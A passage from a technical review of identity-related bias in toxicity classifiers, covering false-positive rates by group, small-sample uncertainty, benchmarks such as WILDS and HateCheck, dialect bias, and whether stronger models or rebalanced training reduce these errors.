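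Calibration is compatible with some kinds of equality between groups. Petersen and colleagues show that scores can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal subgroup AUCs. They add that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. Calibration and equal error rates strictly conflict only when both are required of the scores or both are required of the decisions.

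Which condition matters most depends on what a flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal FNRs for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal FPRs where a false positive means detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. By the same reasoning, if a site automatically deletes flagged comments, FPR gaps matter most. If flags only send comments to a moderator, wrong flags do less harm, and it matters more that the site catches abuse of every group at the same rate.

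Some of an FPR gap may also come from the kinds of discussion in which a group is mentioned. Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the comparison data to match the group on a chosen characteristic. They tested this on simulated and census data, but a researcher could use it to compare harmless comments about gay people with harmless background comments from equally heated threads. If the gap persisted, heated discussion wouldn't fully explain it. If the gap disappeared, the errors might still be avoidable, because the method can't show whether comments in heated threads are inherently hard to classify or the model just handles them poorly.

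### Sampling error in small groups

Subgroup measures are less certain than overall ones because they use fewer comments. Suppose the test set in the opening example had only 5,000 comments. About 100 would mention the group, and 72 of those would be harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged 14 of them, the measured FPR would be 19.4%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, has the limits

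$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of comments and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.194$ and $n = 72$, this gives 0.210 ± 0.090, or 12% to 30%. For the background, 90 wrong flags among 4,508 harmless comments give an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%.

Even this small test shows that the group's FPR is higher. It also narrowly excludes the 9.1% that equal precision and recall would produce. But it is nearly useless for estimating the FNR, because the group has only 28 toxic comments. If the classifier misses eight of them, the interval runs from 15% to 47%.

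Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many comments. To measure an FPR of 20% to within two percentage points, a researcher needs about 1,540 harmless comments about the group. Such comments make up 1.44% of this example's comments, so a random test set would need about 107,000. The test set can be smaller if the researcher selects comments that mention the group, provided the selection method doesn't favour comments that are easy or hard for the classifier.

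*WILDS* tripled the size of the original test set for this reason and merged some identities, such as Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist, into "other religions". That merged group still has only 520 toxic test comments, enough to measure an accuracy near 57% to within about four points. After merging, a classifier could treat Jewish and Hindu people very differently without the combined figure showing it. Surana kept Jewish people separate in a test set of about 20,000 comments, but could not report a BNSP AUC for Jewish, Black, Muslim, or gay or lesbian people because each subgroup had fewer than 50 toxic comments.

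The method of calculating the interval also matters. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples. If a classifier flags none of 20 harmless comments, no resample can contain a wrong flag, so the bootstrap interval for the false positive rate is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses Wilson intervals for rates. For AUC, it replaces the common DeLong method in groups of 50 or fewer and wherever the measured AUC is exactly 1, because DeLong's intervals are poor in those cases.

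Testing many groups also raises the chance that one will look bad by luck alone. If a researcher makes 16 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and there are no real differences, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is 56%. Testing combinations of identities adds many more comparisons. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and most of those pairs appear together in few comments.

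Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to chance because it is the lowest of several estimates. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in each of 16 separate groups, and each group had 100 test comments, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 73%. *WILDS* averages its results over five training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training. Averaging doesn't much reduce the error from having few test comments in a group, because all five models are scored on the same comments.

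## Whose harmless comments are wrongly flagged, how often and why?

Classifiers wrongly flag harmless comments especially often when the comments mention groups that toxic comments often mention, such as gay, Black or Muslim people. On Civil Comments, one DistilBERT model flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. The main cause is that words like "gay" are much more common in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, so a model learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Classifiers do even worse on replies that condemn abuse and on slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. In one set of tests, most models flagged more than 60% of each.

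### How an identity word becomes a sign of toxicity

Jigsaw's researchers noticed that classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurs in toxic comments and in all comments. The dataset had 127,820 comments, about 9.6% of them toxic. By Bayes' rule, the share of comments containing a word $w$ that are toxic is

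$$P(\text{toxic}\mid w) = P(\text{toxic}) \times \frac{P(w \mid \text{toxic})}{P(w)}$$

The last column of the table applies this to some of the published frequencies.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
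| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Comparing toxic comments only with non-toxic ones, instead of with all comments, makes the contrast sharper. "Gay" occurs in about 0.23% of non-toxic comments and is about 13 times as common in toxic ones. A model whose only input was whether a comment contained "gay" would minimise its error by scoring comments with the word at 0.58, which is enough to flag them at a threshold of 0.5.

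In a TF-IDF linear model trained on this data, the weight for "gay" is likely to be large and positive. An encoder, or the convolutional network that Dixon and colleagues used, can in principle learn that the word is abusive in some contexts and harmless in others. But it learns this only if treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity causes enough errors in training. By the figures above, the dataset has roughly 640 comments containing "gay", about 270 of them harmless. Only about 26 comments contain "transgender", five of them toxic, so the model has little to learn from. Such small counts also make the percentages for the rarest terms rough.

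The problem is worse for short comments. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence with an identity word has two features that the model associates with toxicity. It also has few other words that could lower the score. In a Jigsaw presentation hosted by Data Council, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" 0.46. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first two.

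Civil Comments has a similar imbalance. Borkan and colleagues report that 8.0% of all its comments are labelled toxic, but the share is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for gay or lesbian people. The rate for heterosexual people may be high because comments that mention them are often arguments about sexual orientation. Some of these differences may come from biased labels rather than from what people wrote, but a model trained on the labels learns to associate these groups with toxicity in either case.

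A higher toxicity score doesn't always disadvantage a harmless comment. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators must approve every comment before publication and read the highest-scoring ones first, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner than others.

### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues tested the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Between those versions, Jigsaw had added harmless training text containing the affected words. The test set had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". For each term, the background was the sentences with the other terms.

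The table gives the BPSN AUC and the chance that a harmless sentence with the term scores higher than a harmless background sentence. The second figure is calculated from the average equality gap and would be near 50% if identity did not affect the model's scores.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Outscores harmless background, version 1 | Outscores harmless background, version 6 |
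|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 85% | 91% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |
| lgbtq | 1.00 | 1.00 | 26% | 53% |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24% | 33% |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random scores. The figure fell to 9% in version 6, but nearly every harmless sentence with "homosexual" or "gay" still scored higher than comparable harmless sentences. A site with a high threshold would benefit from the improvement, but one with a low threshold might still wrongly flag many of these sentences.

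The scores depend on the word as well as the group. Version 1 scored harmless sentences with "gay" far above the background and those with "lgbtq" below it. "Bisexual" raised the scores of harmless sentences even though it was rare in the toxic Wikipedia comments. This may be because neural networks represent related words similarly, so some of what a model learns about "gay" carries over to "bisexual". Perspective's training data may also have differed from the Wikipedia comments.

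Template sentences are good for isolating the effect of a word, but they don't show how often people write such sentences. On real comments from Civil Comments, both versions had lower subgroup and BPSN AUCs than on the templates, and the AUCs varied more between groups. Comments about Black, gay and Jewish people were among the worst affected, and those about men, Christians and Asian people were among the least.

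Among real comments shorter than 100 characters, version 6 was better than version 1 for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no training text. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions performed nearly the same. The added text, much of it short, may not have helped with longer comments. But version 1 had also been less biased on longer comments, so there was less to fix.

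### False-positive rates by group in Civil Comments

*WILDS* gives the error rates of a fine-tuned encoder on 133,782 test comments. With standard training, DistilBERT had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. It would be easy to take the second figure as the accuracy on harmless comments about some minority, but the weak group that the paper names is toxic comments that mention "other religions", such as Judaism and Hinduism. The model got 57.4% of these right, so it missed 43% of them. (The 56.0% is slightly lower because it averages the worst group of each of five training runs, and the worst group can change between runs.)

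A method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error gave the paper's best result, a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%. Simply giving toxic comments more weight reached 69.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from catching more toxic comments of every kind.

The accuracies by identity are more useful for finding out who is wrongly flagged. *WILDS* gives these for a model that appears to have been trained to balance its errors on toxic and harmless comments, since its accuracy on toxic comments about other religions is 72.0% instead of 57.4%. The first and last columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's comment counts and accuracies.

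| Group mentioned | Share toxic | Harmless comments wrongly flagged (FPR) | Toxic comments missed (FNR) | Flags that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% | 57% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% | 54% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% | 53% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 54% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 50% |
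| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% | 49% |

Across the eight groups, the FPR rises with the share of toxic comments, except that men and "other religions", which have nearly the same share, are out of order. We would expect this if the model treats the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, in proportion to how often comments about that group are toxic. But with only eight groups, which also differ in other ways, the pattern doesn't prove that the model does this.

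Precision hardly varies. A flag is right 57% of the time on comments about Black people and 49% of the time on comments about Christians. Yet a harmless comment about Black people is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one about Christians. Chouldechova's formula describes this situation. With a precision of 54% and a recall of 75% in every group, it gives an FPR of about 7% for Christians and 29% for Black people, close to the measured values. If the labels are right, the model would seem fairly even-handed to someone who judges it by the reliability of its flags, but not to someone who writes harmless comments about race.

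The differences between groups in this table are more informative than the FPRs themselves, because the model was apparently trained with the two classes balanced, and standard training would probably give lower FPRs for every group. *WILDS* also can't show how much of the difference is avoidable, because comments about some groups may be harder to judge. Training a model only on comments about one group could test this, but fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, which is too few.

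In Civil Comments, harmless comments about white people are flagged almost as often as those about Black people. Many comments about race probably mention both. This result complicates the usual description of the problem, found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), that systems commonly flag tweets that merely mention a minority, in contrast to tweets that mention a majority. Being a minority doesn't by itself predict a group's FPR, and the share of toxic comments among the training comments that mention the group seems to predict it better.

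### Praise, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Identity words also occur in sentences that oppose abuse. *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), tests for this with 3,728 short sentences in 29 categories. The researchers chose many of the categories after interviewing staff of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eleven categories contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence if fewer than four agreed with its intended label, so disputed labels are much less of a problem here than in Civil Comments.

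Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on the Davidson tweets and the other on a larger set of about 100,000 tweets. The other two were Perspective, using its score for identity attacks, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the share of harmless sentences each one flagged.

| Harmless sentences | Example | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, larger set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
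|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two …" | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Praise of a group | "I love …" | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '… are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling … disgusting" | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Hateful statement negated | "No … deserves to die" | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
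| Reclaimed slurs | A speaker using a slur for themselves | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Swearing without a target | Cursing about a bad day | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

SiftNinja's low false-positive rates don't show that it can recognise harmless sentences, because it also missed 91% of the hateful ones. Perspective missed only about a tenth of the hateful sentences, but it flagged nearly half of those that praise a group. It seems to have learned to associate strong feelings about a group with hatred. It was much better at recognising harmless swearing, so it could take context into account for some words.

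Some of the BERT models' false positives may come from the extra weight that Röttger and colleagues gave to hateful tweets in training. But both models had class weights and the same architecture, so the weighting can't explain why they differ so much on neutral mentions. That difference more likely comes from their different training data.

Reclaimed slurs show the influence of training data even more clearly. For a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves, the model trained on the Davidson tweets classified 17 of 19 sentences correctly, while Perspective and the other BERT model got none right. Röttger and colleagues treated Davidson tweets labelled "offensive" as non-hateful, so this model had probably seen many tweets in which the word was not hate speech. But it wrongly flagged all 32 sentences that used either of two reclaimed anti-gay slurs.

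Other tests have found similar patterns. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) found that scores varied systematically between *HateCheck* sentences that differ only in the group they name. It also found that classifiers tend to mistake sadness about hate speech, or opposition to it, for hate. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that toxic-bert, the original Detoxify model, gave a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman a score of 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second.

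These percentages do not estimate how often a site would wrongly flag its users. *HateCheck* sentences average about nine words, compared with 51 in Civil Comments, and its creators wrote them to be difficult. They also test only for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. A bad result is more informative, because a classifier that flags "I love" followed by the name of a group has a fault, however rare such sentences are.

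### Comments written in a dialect

All the tests above concern the groups that a comment mentions, but Ghimire's main experiment concerns who wrote it. It compares toxic-bert's scores on 10,000 tweets probably in African American English and 10,000 probably in Standard American English. An earlier model had estimated each tweet's dialect, and Ghimire kept only tweets with an estimate above 80%.

| Average score | African American English | Standard American English |
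|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

Ghimire also plots the FPR at every threshold, and the rate is higher for African American English at all of them except the extremes. A site therefore couldn't remove the gap by changing the one threshold it applies to everyone. The median toxicity score for African American English tweets is only about 0.05, so most of them would pass at any usual threshold, and the gap comes from a minority with high scores.

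The experiment treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some surely aren't, so its reported FPR is really the share of tweets flagged. If one sample contains more real insults, they could explain part of the gap. The difference in obscenity scores could reflect more swearing or the same bias. Comparing sentences that say the same thing in both dialects, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", would separate these explanations. Still, the result agrees with what Sap and colleagues found in the training labels, and toxic-bert was trained on labels collected in a similar way.

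### Audits of commercial services and language models

Recent audits still find these problems in commercial moderation services. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, including Perspective. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

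Perspective still had trouble with the word "gay" in 2026, nine years after Jigsaw's researchers described the problem. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. Among the samples about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, so 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless samples begins "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors did badly on this group. These counts leave out the harmless samples that Perspective didn't flag, so they give its precision but not its false positive rate. Language models may also praise gay people in simpler terms than people usually do, which would make the samples more like template sentences than real comments.

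Replacing a toxicity classifier with a language model doesn't necessarily help with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, to test four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation. At least five people from the community concerned had judged each post. No system agreed reliably with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

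The test was hard, partly because nearly half of the posts come from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to mislead classifiers. The annotators were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, information that a moderation system usually lacks. Without it, a post can be ambiguous, and even a perfect reader would sometimes disagree with the annotators. Some of the moderation systems only labelled posts safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang had to treat that label as a judgement about the slur. The general models they tested are also well behind current ones, so newer models may do better.

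*Something Just Like TRuST* compares more groups than any of these audits, but it provides weaker evidence about each one. Accuracy by target group ranged from 41% to 100% across fine-tuned encoders, language models and Perspective. The test set has only 982 comments in 24 categories, eight of which have 11 comments or fewer. Most models did very well on "other gender", which has only two comments. In a group of nine comments, one more mistake lowers accuracy by 11 points, so a range this wide could arise largely by chance.

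Some models had similar rankings of accuracy across groups. For example, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's accuracies and Claude Sonnet's was 0.89. This suggests that some groups' comments are harder to classify in this test set, but it doesn't rule out chance in how the comments were selected, because every model classified the same ones. GPT-3 wrote about 40% of the test comments, and accuracy was 20 points higher on those, so a group could look easy to classify because more of its comments came from GPT-3. Accuracy also combines both kinds of error, so a low figure doesn't show whether a group's harmless comments were wrongly flagged or its toxic ones were missed.

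Identity words cause only some of a site's false positives. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group, and such tweets were the main reason for low precision. The false positives in a random sample of a site's flagged comments would therefore probably be mostly swearing and quarrels. The site would have to select comments that mention a particular group to see how its classifier treats them.

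### Attacks that classifiers miss

A classifier can also fail a group by missing abuse aimed at it. In the *WILDS* figures by identity, the groups with the most wrong flags tend to have the fewest misses. The model missed 20% of toxic comments that mention Black people and 31% of those that mention Christians. If mentioning a group raises every comment's score, the model catches more abuse of that group but also flags more harmless comments. A site that lowered the scores of all comments about Black people to reduce false positives would miss more abuse.

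*HateCheck* found much larger gaps. On sentences that differ only in the group named, the BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified 35% of those about women and 69 to 74% of those about the other six groups. Roughly three-quarters of these sentences are hateful, so the model must have missed at least half of the attacks on women. The BERT model trained on the larger set correctly classified only 37% of the sentences about disabled people. Perspective's accuracy was close to 80% for every group. Röttger and colleagues see the difference between the two BERT models as a sign of how much the composition of the training data matters.

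Perspective was equally accurate for all seven groups on *HateCheck*, but it may not protect them equally in practice, because *HateCheck* contains mostly explicit attacks. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also tested implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language. One example from their sources links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur. All five services missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, who therefore face both kinds of error. A classifier that relies on the word "gay" will flag a harmless sentence that contains it and can miss an attack that doesn't.

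Borkan and colleagues found signs of both errors in Perspective's scores for real comments. Harmless comments that mention an identity tended to score higher than other harmless comments, while toxic comments that mention one tended to score lower than other toxic comments. Harmless and toxic scores were therefore closer together for comments that mention an identity, and Perspective was worse at telling the two kinds apart. Lowering every score for a group, or giving the group its own threshold, can't fix this overlap. The model has to get better at distinguishing abuse of a group from ordinary discussion of it.

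## Does a stronger model or different training reduce the subgroup errors?

Stronger models reduce subgroup errors somewhat but don't remove them. Few studies compare these errors between fine-tuned encoders and TF-IDF linear models. On Civil Comments, encoders rank comments about identity groups better than weaker neural networks do, but two encoders with nearly the same overall AUC can differ quite a lot in how they classify harmless comments about a group. Changing the training can reduce false alarms more than changing the encoder, but the model then usually misses more abuse of the same groups.

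### One weight for every sentence

A linear model gives the word "gay" the same weight in every comment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −3 and the weights are 2.4 for "gay", 2 for "hate" and 0 for all the other words below. For simplicity, each word counts as 1 if it occurs.

| Comment | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We had dinner with friends | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| We had dinner with gay friends | −0.6 | 0.35 |
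| I hate this weather | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| I hate how people treat my gay friends | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| I hate gay people | 1.4 | 0.80 |

The word "gay" adds 2.4 to the total wherever it occurs, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. The last two comments get the same score, although one defends gay people and the other attacks them. If a developer set the weight for "gay" to zero, both would score 0.27, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag the defence but would also miss the attack.

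In a real model, other words such as "friends" would help a little, and the bigram "hate gay" could have its own weight if it appeared often enough in the training data. But the weight for "gay" can't depend on the rest of the comment. If the software rescales every comment's vector to the same length, each word also has more influence in short comments.

An encoder can do better than the linear model because its vector for "gay" depends on the surrounding words, so the word can raise the score of an attack without changing the score of a defence. But if harmless comments containing "gay" are as scarce as in the Wikipedia data, an encoder with standard training can still learn the same shortcut as the linear model.

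### Subgroup scores of different kinds of model

Duchêne and colleagues report subgroup measures as well as overall AUCs for their neural networks on Civil Comments. They combined the identity groups' scores with a power mean, which gives more weight to the groups where a model does worst. In the version Jigsaw used for a Kaggle competition, group AUCs of 0.95 and 0.75 combine to 0.82, below their plain average of 0.85. ResNet44 in the table is a convolutional network.

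| Model | Overall AUC | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, fixed word vectors | 0.953 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| ResNet44, trainable word vectors | 0.966 | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.954 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.957 |
| ALBERT | 0.979 | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| DistilBERT | 0.980 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.964 |
| RoBERTa, standard loss | 0.981 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.962 |
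| RoBERTa, focal loss | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.960 |

A better model can reduce false alarms on comments about identity groups. BPSN AUC rose from 0.788 for the weakest network to 0.901 for the best encoder, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about half. Every kind of network still performed worst on comments about Black, gay, Muslim and white people.

Among the pretrained transformers, overall AUC is a poor predictor of BPSN AUC. Duchêne and colleagues trained ten, including four versions of RoBERTa with different loss functions. The models' overall AUCs differ by at most 0.003 but their BPSN AUCs differ by up to 0.027, and the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.4. DistilBERT has a higher overall AUC than the LSTM but almost the same BPSN AUC. Changing only RoBERTa's loss function moved its BPSN AUC by up to 0.011. Some of these differences may be due to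 chance, since the table appears to give one training run per model.

A model can have a higher BPSN AUC without being better at separating toxic from harmless comments about a group. ALBERT beats DistilBERT on BPSN AUC but has lower subgroup and BNSP AUCs. It seems to give lower scores to both harmless and toxic comments that mention identities, and it's slightly worse at telling the two apart. RoBERTa with focal loss is a more convincing improvement on DistilBERT because both its BPSN and subgroup AUCs are higher.

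Duchêne and colleagues tested no linear model. The best available comparison is by Vaidya and colleagues, who tested a sound TF-IDF logistic regression but no encoder. The regression's average subgroup AUC was 0.900, compared with 0.933 for their best ordinary recurrent network. The network made about a third fewer ordering mistakes than the regression within the groups and two-fifths fewer overall, so its proportional advantage was no greater on comments about identities than elsewhere, although the absolute gap in AUC was larger within the groups (0.033) than overall (0.021).

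The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. A bidirectional LSTM scored 0.932 in one and 0.864 in the other, so the test comments or the way of combining groups must differ a great deal. Logistic regression's higher score (0.900, against 0.881 for RoBERTa) is therefore not evidence that it does better within the groups. Vaidya and colleagues also show their BPSN AUCs only in a chart. The linear baselines of Bikkanur and Zorian and of Khan can't be used instead, because faults in scoring or code probably spoiled both.

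### Larger models and more pretraining

A larger model or more pretraining doesn't reliably improve accuracy for the group where it is lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, fine-tuned five pretrained transformers on Civil Comments with standard training and measured this worst-group accuracy. For the first column of results, they chose each model's settings and stopping point without identity labels. For the second, they used those labels to choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

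| Model | Chosen without identity labels | Chosen with identity labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| SciBERT | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| DistilBERT | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in subgroup errors. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did worse than BERT, but ALBERT has 89% fewer parameters than BERT and had one of the highest BPSN AUCs that Duchêne and colleagues found. RoBERTa did no better than BERT, although it has the same architecture and was trained on much more text.

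GPT-2's 14.7% most likely means that the model flagged very few toxic comments about one of the groups. The figure gives little evidence about whether GPT-2 wrongly flags harmless ones. All five models are from 2020 or earlier, and newer encoders might do better.

### Tweets in African American English

Both fine-tuned transformers and TF-IDF linear models flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a TF-IDF logistic regression on each of five Twitter datasets, including the Davidson tweets. They used sequences of up to three words and tuned the penalty on large weights. They then applied the models to tweets by users whose language an earlier model had associated with mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods.

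| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 91,951 tweets, labelled by crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 20,360 tweets, labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16,849 tweets, labelled for racism and sexism | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
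| 6,909 tweets, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in abuse or vocabulary. A variant of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves occurred in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. A linear model that gives the word a large positive weight will raise the score of every tweet containing it, regardless of what the speaker means.

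To control for vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same charged word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the model trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the model trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, so one frequent word can't explain all of the gaps.

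Davidson and colleagues expected the cause to be the training data rather than the type of classifier, and tests of BERT support this. In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) fine-tuned BERT on two Twitter datasets labelled for racism, sexism, hate or offensive language. Although BERT can use context, it too assigned tweets in African American English to these categories more often than tweets in Standard American English.

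Mozafari and colleagues then reweighted the training tweets to weaken the link between particular phrases and the labels, and report that this reduced the disparity significantly. This method needs no information about the writers. But the test tweets had no labels, so a lower flag rate for African American English could mean fewer false alarms, more missed abuse, or both. The experiment also does not show whether BERT starts with a larger or smaller disparity than a linear model.

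### Why thresholds must match

A model that flags fewer comments will usually have lower false-positive rates for every group, even if it is worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. In this invented example, a linear model and an encoder score the same comments.

| | Linear model, threshold 0.5 | Encoder, threshold 0.5 | Encoder, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 50% | 75% | 50% |
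| Harmless background comments flagged | 1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Harmless comments about the group flagged | 8% | 20% | 5% |

When the encoder's threshold is raised until both models catch half of the toxic comments, the encoder wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about the group than the linear model does. With both thresholds at 0.5, the linear model seems much fairer to the group, but it also catches far less abuse. A fair comparison should match recall, or the total number of comments flagged, before comparing false-positive rates. It should also report how much abuse of each group the models miss, since models with the same overall recall can still differ in their recall for a particular group.

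No study discussed so far has compared a well-tuned linear model with a fine-tuned encoder at matched thresholds. Reichert and colleagues come closest. At a threshold of 0.5, their TF-IDF logistic regression and their two-layer neural network on the same features both wrongly flagged about 3% of comments that mention an identity and 1% of the others. Their LSTM flagged 4% and 2%. The logistic regression and the two-layer network also had similar error rates on toxic comments, so their thresholds happened to match fairly well. The gap between identity comments and others was just as large in the two-layer network as in the logistic regression, but neither that network nor the LSTM was pretrained.

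A second test in the same paper shows how unmatched thresholds can mislead. Reichert and colleagues collected 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention an identity, and assumed that all were harmless. Perspective flagged 10.3% of them and their two-layer network flagged 6.9%, so they concluded that their model was less biased. But the test included no toxic tweets, so a model that flagged nothing would have scored 0%, the best possible result.

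### Adding harmless text

The simplest remedy for the shortcut is to add more harmless examples of the words concerned to the training data. Reichert and colleagues report that Dixon's team at Jigsaw did this with text containing identity terms from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed was non-toxic. Based on the word counts given earlier, adding about 3,200 harmless texts containing "gay" would lower the toxic share of texts with that word from 58% to the dataset's average.

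In a linear model, the extra text lowers the word's weight in every sentence, including attacks. An encoder could learn which contexts make the word harmless. However, encyclopedia articles are written very differently from comments, so the encoder might learn only that an encyclopedic style is harmless and still give toxicity scores that are too high when the word appears in an argument. This could help explain why Jigsaw's similar additions to Perspective's training data improved its scores on template sentences far more than on real comments.

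Balancing the data more aggressively can backfire. When Reichert and colleagues rebalanced their training data, they also evened out the numbers of comments that did and didn't mention an identity, and used a language model to paraphrase some of those that did.

| Model | Identity comments wrongly flagged, before | Others, before | Identity comments wrongly flagged, after | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
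| TF-IDF logistic regression | 3% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Two-layer network, TF-IDF | 3% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
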